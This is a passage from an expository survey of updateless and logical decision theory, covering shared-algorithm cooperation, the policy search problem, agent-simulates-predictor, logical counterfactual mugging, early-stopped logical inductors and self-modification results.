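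Symmetrical payoffs are not enough, however. All three players in the table have the same payoffs, and the only reason the defector can't be exchanged with one of the pair is that it runs a different program. Another participant thought that the agents don't need exact symmetry, and that they should still cooperate in an almost symmetrical dilemma unless the difference is large enough to make them evaluate their options differently. That is plausible, but it again raises the question of how much difference is too much.

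### Shared reasoning, shared beliefs and a shared algorithm

Jim Buhler has tried to list what an agent should believe before it relies on such a likeness. He calls two agents' decisions "entangled" when they depend on each other, so that whatever one chooses is evidence that the other does the same. An agent should have enough confidence in each of these conditions:

- The two agents use compatible decision theories.
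- Their methods of forming beliefs give similar results from similar evidence, and neither agent can change its method alone.
- They have seen compatible evidence.

The agent must also think that entanglement is a reason to cooperate. A CDT agent and its perfect copy are entangled by Buhler's definition, but both defect. Two EDT agents may not be entangled if one believes they are and the other doesn't. How confident an agent must be that the two choices will match depends on the payoffs. In Buhler's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, so a match probability above 5/7 would be enough.

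A commenter objected that it doesn't matter how the beliefs were formed. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same decision algorithm and hold the same beliefs, which they reached by completely different methods and from different evidence. The commenter argued that they should cooperate if both correctly believe that they share the algorithm and the beliefs. Buhler answered that believing in a dependence doesn't create one. If Bob always cooperates, he would still cooperate if Alice defected, even if she believes that their choices are entangled.

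The objection still stands after this answer, because the example requires Bob to use Alice's decision algorithm, and a Bob who always cooperates doesn't. If Alice and Bob run the same algorithm on the same beliefs, they get the same output, however they formed those beliefs. Buhler's conditions matter earlier, when Alice asks why she should expect a stranger to share her beliefs. The usual grounds are similar evidence and similar ways of reasoning. The commenter also conceded that Alice must not be able to change her beliefs so that she defects while Bob keeps cooperating. Buhler came to suspect that the two of them mostly agreed and were describing the same requirements in different terms.

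Nesov proposes that the two agents construct a shared algorithm, so there is no need to find one that both already run. They build it from their *common knowledge*, meaning facts that each knows, knows that the other knows, and so on. Each agent then lets this algorithm, which Nesov calls an adjudicator, influence its action. Row and Column could have an adjudicator that contains the payoff table and returns "Row plays top, Column plays left". Changing its output changes both actions, and neither player has to discover how the other's program corresponds to its own. An adjudicator could also assign different options to Dai's two copies.

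Nesov argues that agents are much more likely to have common knowledge of some facts than of each other's entire decision algorithms. But each must know that the other will listen to the adjudicator, and both must construct the same one. If their versions differ slightly, Kollin's problem returns. They also have to settle how much information the adjudicator has. It needs enough to reach a decision with limited time and memory, but each added fact may exclude an agent who doesn't share it.

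### What would favour one test

Experiments could help choose among the tests based on functions. Researchers could pair programs that share code, share only their outputs on most problems, or share only a way of analysing games. They could then change the payoffs or give both programs a new argument, and record how often the two choices change together. If programs with little common code changed their choices together whenever they analysed the game alike, that would be evidence against requiring the same code or the same function on every input. Demski suspects that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers.

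Such records can't settle the choice between shared function and mere correlation, because both sides can accept the same frequencies for the gene and still disagree about whether those frequencies give the agent a reason to take one box. To make the case for the functional tests, someone would have to define a degree of dependence between different programs that supports cooperation between Kollin's two approximations but excludes the gene and MacAskill's economy, without relying on correlation alone. Bentham's Bulldog strongly doubts that any such definition exists. If he were proved right, a defender of logical decision theory would have to either cooperate only with exact counterparts or accept correlation and explain why the gene is harmless.

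## When to reason about policies, and at what cost

An agent that has found the programs that depend on its policy must still decide how much to calculate before choosing a policy. UDT1.1 compares complete policies, and Dai's game with two numbers had only four. In longer problems, no computer could finish the comparison. Calculating also changes what the agent knows, so an agent that calculates too much before choosing may come to treat a predictor's answer as a settled fact, but one that calculates too little commits to a policy based on poor beliefs.

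### The size of the search

Suppose that an agent has two possible actions and that each action is followed by one of two observations. Its policy needs an entry for every sequence of observations after which it might have to act, including the empty sequence at the start. The numbers grow as follows:

| Steps | Situations in which the agent acts | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 2^31, or about 2.1 billion |
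| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, or about 9 × 10^307 |

Each extra step more than squares the number of policies. Stating the problem is as hard as solving it, because predictors may respond to any part of the policy. A full description of the environment therefore has to give the chance of each observation, after each history, under every policy.

Diffractor's ten-part series of posts *UDT1.01* (2024) looks for a version of UDT that a computer might one day run. It first argues that there is no general shortcut for searching over policies. For any policy π, there is an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent that follows exactly π and a terrible one to every other agent. An agent that searches only some of the policies will fail in the environments built around the others. It can't learn to avoid these failures, because each one rules out only one policy.

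Learning theorists call a set of environments *learnable* if a single strategy could learn to do well in all of them. The set of all environments that respond to policies is far too rich to be learnable. Using a Bayesian prior doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a prior that lets an agent learn quickly must already put most of its weight on something like a learnable set. Diffractor argues that UDT1.1 seems to need no restriction on environments only because whoever states the problem has already put all the information about the environment into the prior.

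### What a restricted class of environments buys

One restriction in the series is *local affineness*. It requires the probability of the next observation to be a sum of separate contributions, one for each thing the agent might do in each situation:

P(o | h, π) = c + Σ w(h′, a) × π(a | h′)

Here h is the history so far, π(a | h′) is the probability that the policy takes action a after history h′, and the weight w(h′, a) measures how strongly that entry of the policy influences what happens after h. The constant c and the weights can differ for each h and o. With two observations and n steps, describing such an environment takes about 2^(2n) numbers. For 10 steps that is about a million, which is large but no longer impractical. The agent can also improve its policy one piece at a time, by working out how a slightly higher chance of one action in one situation would change its overall prospects.

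The restriction excludes Dai's game if a single observation reports the prize. Two copies that choose A with independent probabilities p₁ and p₂ win with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, and the last term makes the effect of one copy's choice depend on the other's.

Local affineness also doesn't explain where the weights come from. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth part of the series, points out that in the simple setting, there is an objective fact about how much an action in one place affects an observation in another, and all versions of the agent agree on it. A real agent would have to work out these effects, and a version that has thought for an hour may disagree with one that has just started.

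This is why Diffractor distinguishes *plannable* observations, for which the agent can write a response in advance, as UDT does for "heads", from *unplanned* ones, for which it can't or didn't. The results of the agent's own thinking are mostly unplanned. To choose a policy, it must estimate such things as the utility of refusing a threat or how much refusing affects the number of threats it receives. These estimates affect what it does, but no entry in the policy specifies how to react to them. The agent could add such entries, but filling them in would require further estimates, which would also be unplanned.

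Diffractor therefore gives up on planning for everything and sets a weaker standard. An agent that reacts freely to its own thoughts should never do worse, by its own estimate, than if it had committed to a response that used only plannable information. UDT1.01 is an algorithm intended to meet this standard. Suppose the agent already has a way to choose how to think in each plannable situation. Diffractor's result is that mixing in a little of UDT1.01 there looks at least as good to the agent as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. If that is true whatever the agent is doing now, it might as well run UDT1.01 all the time. But Diffractor calls the necessary assumptions "concerningly strong", and couldn't simply use a logical inductor to supply the algorithm's estimates.

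### Knowing the prediction too soon

Even if thinking were free, more of it would not always help. Gary Drescher proposed a problem in April 2010 that shows this, and Slepnev published it the following year in *Example decision theory problem*. Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier versions of the prisoner's dilemma that had the same feature. In *agent simulates predictor*, an agent faces Newcomb's boxes and has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire program. The predictor can't run the agent, but she can prove general facts about how it reasons. The trouble comes in three steps:

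1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. It regards the answer as a fact that its choice can't alter. Whatever the answer, two boxes pay $1,000 more than one, so it takes both.
3. The predictor proves that the agent will reason like this, and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor, but knew she was reliable, would take one box and get $1,000,000.

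Some readers thought that the problem contradicted itself, since the prediction depends on the agent when we work out what the predictor does, but not when we work out what the agent does. Another complained that Slepnev hadn't said what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* answers the second complaint with two formal versions in which she then leaves the box empty. Both parties search for proofs, and the agent looks for the best payoff first, from $1,001,000 down to nothing. One party uses PA and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA proves only truths:

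| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length |
| Agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's search is limited, so a proof in PA can trace the agent's program to its end and show what it does. ZFC can prove all this, and also that everything PA proves is true. The agent therefore has a short proof that the box is full if and only if it takes one box. It finds that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box.

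In the second version, the predictor's search is the limited one, so PA can prove what her program outputs. If she fills the box, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If she leaves it empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and that nothing yields more, so the agent again takes both. ZFC can quickly prove that the agent two-boxes, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

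One commenter said that two-boxing might be defensible in the second version, because the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would yield nothing and never proves that it would yield a million. Computing power alone therefore doesn't explain the two-boxing.

In the first version, the agent knows the prediction only as a consequence of its own choice, while in the second it can derive the prediction as the finished result of someone else's calculation.

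A game by Slepnev shows the same disadvantage without any boxes. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes it from Soares and Fallenstein. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who expects the agent to simulate her and then choose its best reply can write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since anything higher would earn it nothing. It would have done better if the human had known that its policy was to write 5 whatever it foresaw.

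A reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any long proof would leave it with only $1,000. Such a proof alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent would also need a rule that let it find the prediction and then disregard it. Nesov suggested that the agent might instead decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, so that the predictor had a chance to work out what the agent would do.

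### A digit of π in place of the coin

UDT disregards the result of the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, which leaves open how much else an agent should disregard. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a problem of Dai's that is the same mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. If the millionth digit of π is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent will have time to calculate the digit when the offer comes, but it must choose its decision algorithm earlier, while it still assigns even and odd a probability of one half each.

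The argument for paying imagines that the agent has to write a successor program, which will face Omega in its place:

1. The agent can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. The agent receives whatever the successor wins or loses.
2. For this problem, the agent has only one thing to decide about the successor, which is whether it pays when asked.
3. That decision is the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The bet is worth $4,950 on average, so the agent writes a successor that pays.

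The successor will hand over the money even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that would itself refuse would therefore want to replace itself with one that pays. To avoid wanting a replacement, it would have to keep acting on a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that later proofs don't change. Judging policies this way is called *logical updatelessness*.

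This conclusion is harder to accept than its counterpart for a coin. After the coin lands heads, tails is still something that could have happened. But if the digit is even, a world in which it is odd contains a contradiction, and the agent is paying $100 for the benefit of that world. One participant in the discussion argued that a UDT agent learns where it is among the possible worlds when it sees how a coin fell, whereas it learns which worlds are possible when it computes a digit of π. The participant concluded, with some hesitation, that the agent shouldn't pay. Hebbar's 2026 procedure gives the same result.

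Another participant doubted that the problem was well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but a correct verification would have shown that it was odd. A third suggested that Omega could find the shortest proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and predict the action in the shorter one. Slepnev's work on spurious proofs gives reason to distrust proof length as a guide to what would have happened, though the suggestion is appealing when the digit takes a long time to calculate and the agent's code is simple.

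*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version without this difficulty. An agent knows a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and takes either a $5 note or a $10 note. A powerful predictor doesn't know the bit but can accurately predict what the agent would do given either value. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. If the reward is $100, for example, taking the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 is worth $57.50 on average, while always taking the $10 is worth $10.

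An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes the 10. If the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, and if the bit is 1, it can no longer control what it would have done on 0. The post compares this problem to poker, and to people who refuse to discuss a subject even when they have nothing to hide, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do. A Bayesian agent could use its prior to choose a policy for both values, but a logical inductor has no such prior.

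### Stopping the inductor early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) uses an inductor's early beliefs in place of the missing prior. On a problem of size n, the agent runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's prices after n steps as input and returns an action.

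In the mugging over π, this agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. It also does well in the agent-simulates-predictor problem if the predictor has time to simulate the choice of policy. The inductor's early beliefs leave the prediction uncertain, so they can reflect that predictable one-boxing leads to a full box. If the predictor fills the box whenever she is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time.

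The outcome depends on f. In Demski's example, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers, but runs it only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. It plants them if it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists. It can't choose that early if its axioms already describe it or its starting information includes its sense data.

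Making f grow more slowly handles more of these cases, but the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent can pay up when a problem depends on easier mathematical facts only if it takes crazier possibilities seriously. He offers no principled way to choose f and calls the method "a dirty trick". The method also fails at Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing, since even the early inductor eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad.

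An early inductor has little time to judge a great many policies. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that it might gain a lot by choosing how to respond to only a few key beliefs, though it isn't clear which ones a sensible scheme would include. Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier inductor, stopped after f(f(n)) steps, could decide how to use the one stopped after f(n). This replaces one choice of stopping time with another, made with even less knowledge. According to another comment on Demski's post, an agent that is too updateless may give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

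By 2025 Demski's objection had become more basic. Demski and colleagues write that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", because it has had no time to make them coherent. Any commitment the agent would have made at that stage is then close to arbitrary, so the agent has little reason to follow through on it.

They hope that a better theory would make the bad starting point matter less, and illustrate the idea with a mugging in which Omega's coin is biased. Every bias is equally likely at first. The agent watches some practice tosses, and then Omega makes the toss that counts, asking for $10 on heads and offering $100 on tails. The right policy depends on how Omega predicts:

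- If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses the probability is 11/12, so it should refuse.
- If Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should always pay. Being willing to pay after a given run of tosses adds $50 times the probability of that run, and costs at most $10 times the same probability.

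UDT1.1 gets both cases right using the same prior. It acts as if it had learned from the practice tosses if and only if Omega takes them into account. An agent with a poor logical prior might similarly act on its later calculations when no predictor responds to what it would have done without those calculations.

Nobody has yet shown how to build such an agent. A policy needs a list of possible observations, and for an agent that learns by thinking, the closest thing to an observation is its complete state of belief. But a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence it has priced, so it would have no price for that one. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has modified logical induction so that its changes of belief count as Bayesian updates, which UDT can treat as observations. Demski and colleagues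 conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough to adapt UDT1 to this setting.

### Whose starting point?

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on an earlier version of logically updateless choice, thinks no such repair can remove the dependence on the agent's prior. For each thing it might later learn, an updateless agent has to decide in advance whether to let its actions depend on it. An agent that lets them depend on it can respond well to what it finds but may be exploited for its responsiveness, while one that doesn't is harder to exploit but may be stuck with a bad response. Soto argues that no rule can settle this choice without relying on beliefs, so agents with different priors will settle it differently.

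In Slepnev's number game, two agents that can simulate each other could both end up with nothing. Suppose each starts out believing that the other will adapt to whatever it does, so each adopts the policy of writing 9 no matter what it learns. Either could have avoided this outcome by responding to the other's policy, but each had decided beforehand not to.

Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, such an agent learns by reacting to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto accepted this, and agreed that an agent that simply wants the best result according to its prior should be updateless. But he was concerned with several agents doing this from different priors, and he had seen no convincing argument that most highly intelligent agents would start from beliefs that let them coordinate. Yudkowsky's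 reply leaves that question open, because the past self whose wishes guide the agent already holds the disputed prior.

### Whether an agent would keep its own rule

One reason to accept these drawbacks is that an agent that updates may want to rewrite itself, as the successor argument showed. Demski and colleagues therefore ask when an updateless agent would leave its decision rule alone. In their model, some actions are self-modifying: they change other entries in the agent's policy. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the policy, as when a robot only pretends to apply a soldering iron to its circuits.

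UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the agent's expected utility depends only on how it effectively behaves, and not on whether it got there by modifying itself. Under that assumption, for every policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally valuable one that behaves the same way without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. A powerful agent would have to do new thinking in each situation, so they want a result in which the agent trusts its later choices without being able to predict them.

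UDT1 chooses one entry at a time, so it is a better model of such an agent. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in Dai's game with two numbers, and it would then have reason to turn itself into UDT1.1. Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. UDT1 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they admit that they come close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

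Their third result gives the agent more of the reasoning to do. It rests on five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying action changes exactly one entry in the policy, which isn't its own, and can't install another self-modifying action.
- Such an action is worth the same as its harmless double would be if the other entry already had the new value.
- The agent expects its best choice in another situation to remain the best when it considers the two situations together.
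- The agent knows that it follows UDT1, though not which actions this will lead to.
- When the agent supposes only that it will make the best choice in another situation, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew what that choice was.

Under these assumptions, the agent values nothing it could force itself to do later more than what it expects to choose anyway, so it has no reason to force its later choice. Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. An agent that is still uncertain about the results of its own calculations would often not know this. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own probabilities, which raises problems of self-reference that Demski and colleagues leave for later work.
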